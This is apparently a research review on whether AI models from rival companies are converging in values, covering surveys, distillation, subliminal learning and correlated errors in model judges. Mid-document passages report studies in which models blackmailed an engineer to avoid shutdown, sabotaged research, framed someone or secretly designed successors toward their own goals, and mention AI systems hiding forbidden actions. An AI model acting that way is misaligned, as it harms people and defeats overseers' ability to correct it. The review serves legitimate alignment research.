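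Tunguz concludes that a model's lab of origin is a weaker predictor of its values than choices about training and alignment. The pairs he names fit that view, but they don't show how much the company matters on average. Estimating that would require comparing distances within companies with distances between them across all 25 models. The map also reduces a long questionnaire to two numbers, so GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 could occupy the same spot and still disagree on many questions. Changing the order of the answer options can move answers as far as a change of country, so some of the distance between models may come from the questionnaire's format.

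Other work shows that a model's country of origin is an unreliable guide to its values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), the testing company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions in several languages. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and described extensive documentation of violations. Models from different American companies also differ. PsyPost describes a study by De Bie and colleagues in which Gemini strongly favoured progressive values and environmentalism, while Grok tended towards conservative nationalism.

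But a model's position on a survey may not predict how it behaves. In the stress test, a user who described themselves as undecided asked which presidential candidate to vote for, and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with conservative nationalism.

In a larger survey-based study, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) emphasise the likeness between models. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and scored the answers on ten basic values, including power, tradition and self-direction. For comparison, they also scored the answers of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The models formed a tight cluster outside the range of human populations, with companies' closed models closest together and smaller open-weight models more scattered. Most models differed more from the country most similar to them than the two most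 different countries differed from each other.

The last finding concerns how far models are from people. Models could all be equally far from people and still differ widely from one another. The visible clustering is more relevant, but it comes from a two-dimensional picture of ten-dimensional data, which can distort distances. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also report that different models gave highly distinct views in response to identical prompts. Their results and *The Economist*'s are compatible if models vary much less than people do but still differ consistently from one another.

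### Do preferences converge as models improve?

The main evidence that models' values are becoming more alike comes from *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how much 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models value each of 500 outcomes, then compared every pair of models. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, valued the outcomes more similarly, even across model families. Most models also clustered together politically on a separate set of 150 proposals for American policy.

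Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' values converge because the models are pretrained on overlapping data. If so, their result is weak evidence that future models will stay alike, because their values could separate again as companies add their own text to the training data.

Part of the trend may come from measurement noise. Weak models answer less consistently, and Mazeika and colleagues found that contradictory cycles, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, became rarer with capability and fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Suppose that a model's measured utilities are the sum of a part shared with other models, a part of its own and random error. The correlation between two equally noisy models is then

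shared variance / (shared variance + own variance + error variance).

If the variances were, say, 4, 2 and 6, the correlation would be 0.33. If better models had no error, it would rise to 0.67, even though the models' underlying preferences were no more alike. One way to correct for this is to compare how often two models agree with how often each agrees with itself on repeated questions, much as Qiu and colleagues did for the content of answers.

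Some of the remaining convergence could also reflect better comprehension. If a list includes outcomes that nearly everyone would call good or bad, models will agree more on those outcomes as they understand the descriptions better. This agreement is real, but it is little evidence of how models choose when two good things conflict, which is where the stress test found that different companies' models diverged.

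*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related trend with the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Across 75 model configurations, the distance *D* from human preferences shrank with the number of parameters *S* roughly as

*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10).

Ten times as many parameters reduced a model's distance from the human average by about 21%. Two models that are each within *D* of the same average can be at most 2*D* apart, so reducing *D* lowers the maximum difference between them. This doesn't show that the models move closer to each other, and model size explained only half of the variation.

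### Similar answers to open questions

Different models often give the same answer to open-ended requests, where they have the most freedom to differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. The paper argued more generally that models repeat themselves and one another, and that this threatens human creativity in the long term.

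Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5%, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, which total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Jiang and colleagues had also privately shared responses from 43 models, in which a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

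The second cluster therefore mostly disappears, while the river metaphor remains. One dominant metaphor across three companies' models is even stronger evidence that rivals' models are alike than two would be. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it exaggerates how alike models are in general.

Their other criticism is of the baseline, which was also an issue in the debate over CKA. Jiang and colleagues compared embeddings of whole answers and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Their baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which had a median similarity of only about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured such pairs and found medians of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20 to 32% of pairs above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind*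 exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains even against the stricter baseline.

Nobody collected answers from people, who might also compare time to a river more often than to anything else. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied. The similarity here seems to be partly a default habit, since models can produce other ideas when the prompt encourages it.

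Embeddings may also miss the differences that matter most in a value conflict. Two answers about internet prices could cover the same rural customers, costs and duty of fairness but recommend opposite policies. Their embeddings might be close even if their scores on the stress test's scale were five points apart.

### How alike answers can still identify their model

Rivals' models can give similar answers and still be easy to tell apart. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier on many of their answers to identify which model wrote each one. The classifier was very accurate across a wide variety of model combinations. For post-trained models, it did better than chance even when given only the first few tokens.

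The two findings are compatible because a classifier adds up many small clues that a comparison of ideas mostly ignores. Suppose two models both compare time to a river in 80% of their answers but differ in 101 minor habits, such as a favourite opening word or a fondness for dashes. A guess based on any one habit identifies the right model 60% of the time. If the habits are independent, a majority vote of 25 of them is right about 85% of the time, and a vote of all 101 is right about 98% of the time, even though the ideas in the answers could be identical. Real habits overlap, so a classifier would need more of them, or stronger ones, to be as accurate. This explanation fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that models are far more alike in the overall meaning of their answers than in how they close them.

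The signatures go beyond punctuation and favourite words. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a text's origin remained detectable after paraphrasing or translation, so something about what a model includes, or how it orders it, must survive the change of wording. Models can differ in this way without differing in values. A model that always lists the risks before the benefits is easy to recognise, but it may give the same advice as one that lists them afterwards.

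A classifier can also tell models apart by small differences, as long as they are consistent. Given enough text, it could be nearly as accurate if two models were slowly converging as if they were slowly diverging. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that companies' models have become less alike.

### Change over successive releases

No 2026 study seems to have tracked how differences in values between companies' models change over successive releases, though several come close. *Do LLMs Have Values?* includes both older and newer models, but it mainly compares models with people. Anthropic compares only its own models. *The Moving Target* (2026) follows four families of open-weight models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) through successive generations. It tests their trustworthiness and concludes that nobody should assume one release's score still holds for the next. The Moral Machine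 study found no trend over time beyond the effect of model size.

Such comparisons are also harder because newer models tend to answer more decisively. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that older models such as Llama 2 often gave intermediate probabilities to the two options in a dilemma, while newer and larger ones, including GPT-5.1, strongly favoured one option. If two companies' models choose an action with probabilities of 55% and 45%, they differ by 10 points. If their successors favour the same options but with probabilities of 95% and 5%, they differ by 90. A study that compared average answers would report a large divergence in values, although neither company's model had changed sides.

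A study of the trend would need to give the same conflicts to several models from each company at each date, let them answer that they are indifferent, and record refusals separately. It would also need to use the same judge throughout and compare the gap between companies with the gap between models from the same company. Researchers could already repeat two existing tests on every new release, because the stress test's scenarios are public and the Center for AI Safety publishes its dashboard's exact prompts and the outcome of each comparison.

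## Where a model's values come from

The main reason to expect models' representations to converge is that accurate predictors have a common target. If one model expects a bridge to carry 40 tonnes and another expects 60, at least one is wrong, and more evidence about bridges will move it towards the right answer. Whether values also have a common target is disputed.

Imagine that two companies train models to predict turnout at a local election. Both models correctly predict that 48% of residents will vote if nobody contacts them, 52% if they get a reminder, and 41% if they get a letter with the wrong date. One company then rewards its model for raising turnout and the other rewards its model for lowering it. Write *P*(*o* | *a*) for the probability of outcome *o* after action *a*, and *U*(*o*) for the turnout in that outcome. Both models can calculate

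Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*)

for every action and get the same answers. The first model picks the action with the highest total, which is the reminder, and the second picks the one with the lowest, which is the false letter. Better predictions would make both models better at their jobs without making the jobs any more alike. An election can prove a forecast wrong, but no turnout figure could prove that the second model has the wrong goal.

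Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can reply that a sufficiently capable reasoner would discover that deceiving voters is wrong. But the second model could know this, and predict exactly what an ethicist would say about the letter, while its training still rewarded it for sending the letter. Moral truth would make models converge only if recognising it also moved them to act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether it does so even in people.

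### Human text as a common target

One argument for continued similarity is that models get their values from human writing, most of which companies share. Anthropic's specification for its main models, *Claude's Constitution*, says Claude can be expected to reason with human concepts by default because so much of its training text came from people. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences, and they suspected a similar cause. People praise honesty more often than fraud, so models that learn from their writing might all begin with similar leanings.

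A text predictor is trained to predict everything people write, including the speeches of villains. A perfect predictor would write a convincing swindler whenever the text called for one. Rival models trained on the same text therefore learn to write the same characters. Which character answers users depends partly on how that text leads a model to expect an AI assistant to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) calls this expectation the alignment prior and tests how easily a developer can change it.

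Researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or described malevolent machines, which made up about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other. The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

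Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model must design its successor and can make it follow either the developers' goals or, secretly, the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 tested whether the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
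|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the 45% may partly reflect a small model's confusion rather than a leaning. The rise to 51% is also weak evidence, since it didn't extend to the other scenarios. The error bars reflect variation across eight ways of presenting the questions, not across repeated training runs, so a six-point difference could come from the random seed. The fall from 45% to 9% is much harder to explain by the seed.

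All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model whose pretraining included text about misaligned AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

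These results only partly support the common-target reply. The web text that companies share seems to give their models a common starting point, but private documents making up 1% of the total moved one model far from it. The developer doesn't have to pretrain a new model, because adding the documents in the last tenth of base training produced most of the benefit.

Shared text could also make models differ. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that if models learn how to behave from text about AIs in general, they might also learn from what people write about "Claude", "Grok" or "ChatGPT". Two companies could then train on the same web pages and get models with different characters, because each model would adopt the behavior described under its own name. Forethought adds that post-training might greatly weaken this effect.

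### What the company wants and what the data teaches

Models from different companies express measurably different values when values conflict. They may differ because the companies want their models to have different values, because the training data teaches something other than what the companies want, or by chance. An experiment can separate these causes by varying one and holding the others fixed.

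In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two specifications that recommended the same cheeses for different reasons. One recommended cream cheese over Brie because it was affordable, and the other because it was American. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on synthetic documents generated from each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. When asked about art, transport and fashion, the first model tended to prefer cheaper things. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Each condition used four random seeds, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain the difference.

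The cheese conversations were consistent with both sets of values, so what the models learned from them depended on the reasons they had learned beforehand. Much of a company's fine-tuning data is probably also consistent with more than one set of values. Two laboratories that bought identical example answers could therefore end up with models that behave alike on familiar requests and differently on new ones. But in the cheese experiment, the specification influenced the model only through documents made from it, so a company that publishes a distinctive specification but trains on little that reflects it can't expect a distinctive model.

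Anthropic's and OpenAI's specifications differ in style as well as content. Anthropic's relies more on explained values and OpenAI's more on explicit rules. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reasons for the rules and one that added detailed subrules. Both longer versions made models behave better in unfamiliar situations, but the explanations did more than the subrules to prevent models from twisting a rule to justify harm. One Qwen model did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Companies that agree on every rule could still get models that break the rules at different rates and for different reasons.

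Training data can also change values in ways that no specification calls for. The Allen Institute publishes the data and intermediate versions of its OLMo 3 models, so researchers could follow the values of the 7-billion-parameter version from one training stage to the next. They gave each version 43,960 requests that set two values against each other, using the method of Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, and counted the value that an answer favoured more as the winner. From the results, they estimated a score *s* for each of 265 values. In the model they used, the probability that value *i* beats value *j* is

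1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))),

so a value with a lead of one point wins about 73% of the time.

The ranking of values changed most during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, less during fine-tuning on worked-out reasoning, and least during RL. The researchers attribute the small change during RL to OLMo's tasks, such as mathematics, which have answers a program can check and so reward few opinions. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that RL on correctness moves a model relatively little. It also suggests that buying more coding tasks would do little to give a company's model distinctive values. RL with rubrics that score tone or judgment could have a larger effect, but OLMo's training didn't include it.

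Fine-tuning raised cautious values, such as age-appropriateness, because the data included safety examples. Preference optimisation then lowered them and raised values such as goal orientation and luxury. After that stage, the model would validate a user's psychotic beliefs, even though the Allen Institute had curated the data. Some of the preference data favoured refusing such requests, but the model didn't follow those examples.

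The topic of a dataset is a poor guide to its effect on values. Three Llama models, trained separately on harmful advice about finance, medicine and sport, ended up with similar value rankings. Training OLMo on faulty computer code lowered some safety-related values, even though the coding requests were harmless. A model became more cautious when trained on only the more cautious half of WildChat, a public collection of conversations, than when trained on the whole collection. Two companies can therefore give their models similar values after buying unrelated data, or different values after filtering the same public archive differently.

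Refusals complicate these rankings because, for many values, the answer that most strongly favoured the value was a refusal, so a model that refuses often will seem to hold all of those values. Claude models tended to score higher on values that more often called for refusal, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 tended to score lower on them, and both correlations were strong. Part of the apparent difference in character between companies' models may therefore reflect how readily they refuse. The values still tended to rise and fall together when the researchers used requests that didn't invite refusals, which suggests that a broader tendency towards caution also contributes.

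Chance is the least studied of the three causes. Each released version of OLMo and each commercial chatbot comes from a single sequence of training stages. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to repeat the later stages with new random seeds and test every copy on the same value conflicts to find out how much of the difference between Claude's and GPT's values is due to chance.

### How far alignment training reaches

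A company can give its model distinctive values only if training on some situations changes what the model does in others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic using fictional dilemmas in which models from across the industry had behaved badly. In one dilemma, Claude manages a company's email and learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair; some models given this scenario blackmailed him.

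Kutasov and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 through three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI resisted temptation reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then had Claude write new answers that also discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on those answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of them, about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

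A quite different dataset worked equally well with only 3 million tokens. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma, such as whether to get around some form of oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and Claude gave advice. The model never had to act on its own during training, but it behaved better when it did so in the tests. It also did better on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour than models trained on imitations of the tests.

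Before training, Claude rewrote the advice in each example to follow Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%, although the constitution was the same and the original prompts came from the same process. A company's ability to turn its specification into good examples can therefore matter about as much as the specification's content.

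In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of such documents persisted through later RL on harmlessness tasks, although this doesn't show that they would persist through RL that rewards cheating.

Seven months after that post, Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

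The two accounts are compatible. The fall from 22% to 15% is an example of poor generalisation, and the better methods succeeded on a limited set of tests with older models. Kutasov and colleagues also found signs that the training had only partly worked. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what it believes than when asked what Claude believes.

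Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 misbehaved mainly because its safety training was mostly chat and barely covered tool use. They think that in situations the training didn't cover, the model acted as its pretraining text suggested an AI in a dramatic story would. If this is right, rival models should differ most in situations their makers trained for and be more alike in situations nobody anticipated, where their behavior comes from similar pretraining text. Two companies' models could then seem more different in ordinary conversation than they are overall. Companies can also change this default behavior, but only by training on enough of their own material about how an AI should behave.

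### Inheritance from earlier models

Much of a new model's training data comes from older models, including their successful attempts at problems with checkable answers. Forethought thinks almost all current language models are trained on some kind of synthetic data, and argues that this could pass on values that nobody chose to preserve.

One objection is that laboratories select these attempts because they solve problems. A proof or a working program expresses few values, and a laboratory can track and replace the small share of data it chose for the values that data expresses.

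Forethought replies that selecting for success doesn't remove everything else. In experiments it cites, a student model picked up a teacher's intentions even after researchers removed every case in which the teacher acted on them. In others, a teacher's preference passed to the student even though another model had screened the data specifically for that preference. Forethought also appeals to the idea that training a model to give a certain answer teaches it to be the sort of character who would give that answer. On this view, a model trained on billions of words by its predecessor learns that predecessor's character in great detail.

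Simple arithmetic supports the reply by showing that filtering for correct answers makes a habit rarer only if the habit causes mistakes. If a model mentions risks before benefits in 60% of its attempts, and this habit has no effect on whether an attempt succeeds, then 60% of the successful attempts will also contain the habit. If the habit instead raises the success rate from 50% to 55%, the odds of finding it among the successful attempts are 10% higher than before filtering. Ten generations of copying and filtering would then raise its share from 60% to about 80%.

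The argument is strongest for traits that are hard to notice. Forethought accepts that companies can probably train away a specific, visible behaviour by adding data that counters it. A general attitude would be harder to change from one release to the next because developers may not recognise it or know which data to replace. There is no good estimate of how much of the similarity between successive models comes from this kind of inheritance.

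Companies have other reasons to keep a model's character stable. Rewriting a specification means getting lawyers, engineers and executives to agree again, and the current version has already gone through billions of conversations. Users also object to change, which is partly why OpenAI found it hard to retire GPT-4o. Other firms build software that relies on a model refusing certain requests, and they would have to add their own safeguards if it stopped. All of this helps keep each company's models similar to their predecessors, which helps preserve existing differences between companies.

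Public expectations can make companies' models more alike in the behaviour that people watch most closely, even if their training data has nothing in common. If people come to expect every chatbot to discuss its own maker impartially, a company that dropped this standard would risk losing customers or attracting regulators' attention. Forethought considers such pressure plausible but can't tell how strong it will be.

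### Learning from a competitor's model

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer fine-tunes one model, the student, to reproduce the answers of another, the teacher. Researchers call this hard-label distillation because the training data includes only which tokens the teacher selected.

In soft-label distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gave to other tokens as well as the one it chose. If the teacher continues "My favourite season is" with "spring" 60% of the time and "autumn" 35%, the probabilities reveal both preferences, while a single answer would reveal only one. In an increasingly common version, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. The student is then trained to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its probabilities and the teacher's.

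A company can easily do this with its own models, but a competitor who pays for answers usually gets only text. Distillation within a company can therefore transmit much more detail than distillation between companies.

When a company trains its model on answers from a rival's model, its model learns whatever those answers openly express, including what the rival's model refuses to do and how it weighs competing considerations. This is the most direct way for two models to become more alike without sharing original data. It could also undo some of the effect of private data. If one laboratory spends heavily on expert advice and another trains on the resulting model's answers, the second gets part of the benefit without seeing the experts' work.

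Outsiders can't easily establish how often rivals train on one another's outputs, because a finished model doesn't include a record of which models' outputs it was trained on. The practice is routine in research. Tice and colleagues, for example, used models from the Allen Institute, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, among others, to produce the 15 million documents for their experiment. That shows how easy the practice is, but not how much of a commercial model's character comes from a competitor.

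Anthropic considers distillation a serious enough problem to build defences against it. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, quotes the safety documentation for Claude Fable 5, which lists distillation attempts alongside cybersecurity, biology and chemistry as areas where the company intervenes. According to the documentation, users can see these interventions, unlike the hidden limits Anthropic placed on the model's help with AI research and later withdrew after criticism. Breunig thinks such measures may serve both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests.

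If such restrictions work, companies will learn less from one another's models and continue to learn from their own. Existing differences in values would then be more likely to last, even if no company bought another private dataset. If rivals get around the restrictions, the most widely copied models will disproportionately influence other companies' models.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same procedure:

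1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Take a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats, and fine-tune it on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. Ask this student about its favourite animal.

A student model often expresses a preference for cats after training only on numbers generated by a teacher model with that preference. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for several animals in a small Qwen model. It mostly failed when the teacher and student began as different models.

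A short calculation shows why a common starting point helps. Suppose both models start with weights *θ*, and the teacher's love of cats comes from a small change *δ* to those weights. On number sequences, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly *Jδ*, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

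Δ = *η* *J*ᵀ*J* *δ*,

where *η* is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

*δ*ᵀΔ = *η* ‖*Jδ*‖².

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the subject of the data. It moves towards the teacher unless the change leaves the teacher's outputs on that data unchanged. A student with other starting weights has a different *J*, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to cats, so the calculation no longer guarantees anything. The calculation also covers only one small step and leaves out the randomness in sampled numbers, so it can't predict how strong the effect will be.

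Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait inside the models. They computed a direction by taking the difference between the teacher's average representations with and without the instruction to love an animal. The student learned nearly the same direction from the numbers. When they blocked that direction in the teacher while it generated the numbers, the student hardly picked up the preference.

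Pushing a model's representations in the cat direction makes it talk about cats. It also makes some numbers slightly more likely, by an accident of that particular model. A student built on the same model can imitate these numbers by learning the same direction, which makes it talk about cats too. In another model, the same numbers don't correspond to that direction. Blank and colleagues found that applying OLMo's own trait directions made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same traits. Two models can represent animals in similar ways but link them to different numbers.

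The pattern in the numbers can be very simple. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers. They replaced all the numbers in an unbiased model's answers with random draws at those frequencies. These random sequences produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models, so order and context must matter more in OLMo.

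Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a method that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. A Qwen student that had learned to prefer wolves named them in about 50% of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 13% without it. The unmodified model's rate was 9%.

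Tang and colleagues, however, got the effect when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. They also found that it can pass between different models, though much more weakly. As a control, they trained some students on numbers from a teacher without the preference, then counted how many of the other students showed a stronger preference than every control.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
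|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is how much the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal rose. Even when the student and teacher didn't share starting weights, transfer succeeded much more often than chance would explain, and one student gained 61 points. But a typical transfer between different models was tiny. The models are also very small by current standards, and the percentages depend on the range of training settings Tang and colleagues tried.

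The effect extends beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then had it answer unrelated instructions. A student built on the same Qwen model improved at letter counting by 16.8 percentage points after training on those answers. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes developed a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

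### Separate lineages

Successive models from one company often meet the conditions for subliminal learning because they share a pretrained model, as OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series reportedly do. A later model that trains on an earlier one's mathematics or code could then pick up traits that no reader would find in the data. Soft-label distillation makes this more likely. Tang and colleagues found that it passed on preferences more consistently and with less training than hard labels did. Removing suspicious text offers limited protection here, because the student writes the text and the trait comes through the teacher's probabilities.

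This hidden channel is much narrower between rivals with separately pretrained models. A company that trained on a competitor's number sequences, or perhaps its bare code, would probably acquire few of the competitor's unrelated traits. Ordinary prose is more likely to transmit them. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed between model families through natural text even after filtering. An attitude can show in prose in many ways that a different model can also learn from, such as the choice of examples. Distillation between companies should therefore spread the attitudes that show in writing but leave many model-specific quirks behind.

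When a company pretrains a new model from fresh random weights, traits hidden in numbers or code generated by the old model should pass to it less easily. The new model can still learn from its predecessor's prose, and the company may keep the same specification and staff. Hidden traits could also pass between companies whose models share a starting point. If two start-ups build on the same open-weight Qwen model and one trains on the other's outputs, traits could pass between them as they would between two releases from a single laboratory.

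## Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

People often ask a second model to check the first one's answers, and companies use one model to grade another. This helps only if the second model gets some things right that the first gets wrong. Two companies' models could differ in values and style and still fail on the same questions.

### Measuring shared mistakes

The simplest measure is how often two models give the same answer, but it misleads when the models are accurate, because each question has only one right answer for them to agree on. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%. When both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option a third of the time, so they agree on about 81.3% of the questions. Two models with 50% accuracy and unrelated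 mistakes would agree on only 33.3%.

Error agreement avoids this problem by counting only the questions that both models get wrong. It is the share of those questions on which they give the same wrong answer. Unrelated models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree one third of the time, whatever their accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept all the questions and corrected for chance instead. Their score is

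*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp),

where *c*_obs is the observed agreement and *c*_exp is the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Two models with 90% accuracy that agree on 85% of four-option questions score (0.85 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.20. Two models with 50% accuracy that agree on only 60% score 0.40. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a model split 51 to 49 between two options counts as very similar to one split 49 to 51.

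Many studies report error correlation instead. They mark each question 1 if a model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, then correlate the two models' marks. The correlation is 0 if the models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same questions, even if their wrong answers differ.

### Evidence from leaderboards

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculated error agreement for every pair of models on two public leaderboards.

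| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Error agreement expected by chance | 0.33 | 0.127 |
| Average error agreement | 0.60 | 0.423 |
| Pairs of models above chance | 97.5% | 100% |

Models would agree by chance less often on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Outsiders can't tell whether distillation or some other hidden connection explains such close agreement.

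More accurate models had higher error agreement, even across companies. On Helm, error agreement was about 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Being from the same company added 0.02, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added about 0.135. On HuggingFace, the same rise in accuracy added 0.05, less than sharing a company (0.066) or a base architecture (0.076).

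Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their chance-corrected score. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which counts against the idea that post-training makes models less alike, at least in their mistakes of knowledge and reasoning. But both studies date from 2025 and mostly cover models that predate the heavy spending on private practice tasks.

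Shared mistakes distort grading when one model judges another. In an invented example, a judge model is right on 80 of 100 questions and the model it grades is right on 60. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15. The judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own. If the models give the same wrong answer on a third of the 15 questions they both miss, the graded model scores 55 + 5 = 60, its true accuracy. If that share is 0.6, it scores 55 + 9 = 64.

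When Kim and colleagues used the answers of leading models in this way, every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers wrong whenever they had gotten the question wrong themselves.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. A judge from another company can still be biased in this way if it makes similar mistakes to the model it is judging.

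### Forecasting errors

Models also make similar errors when they forecast events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed the 27% of questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

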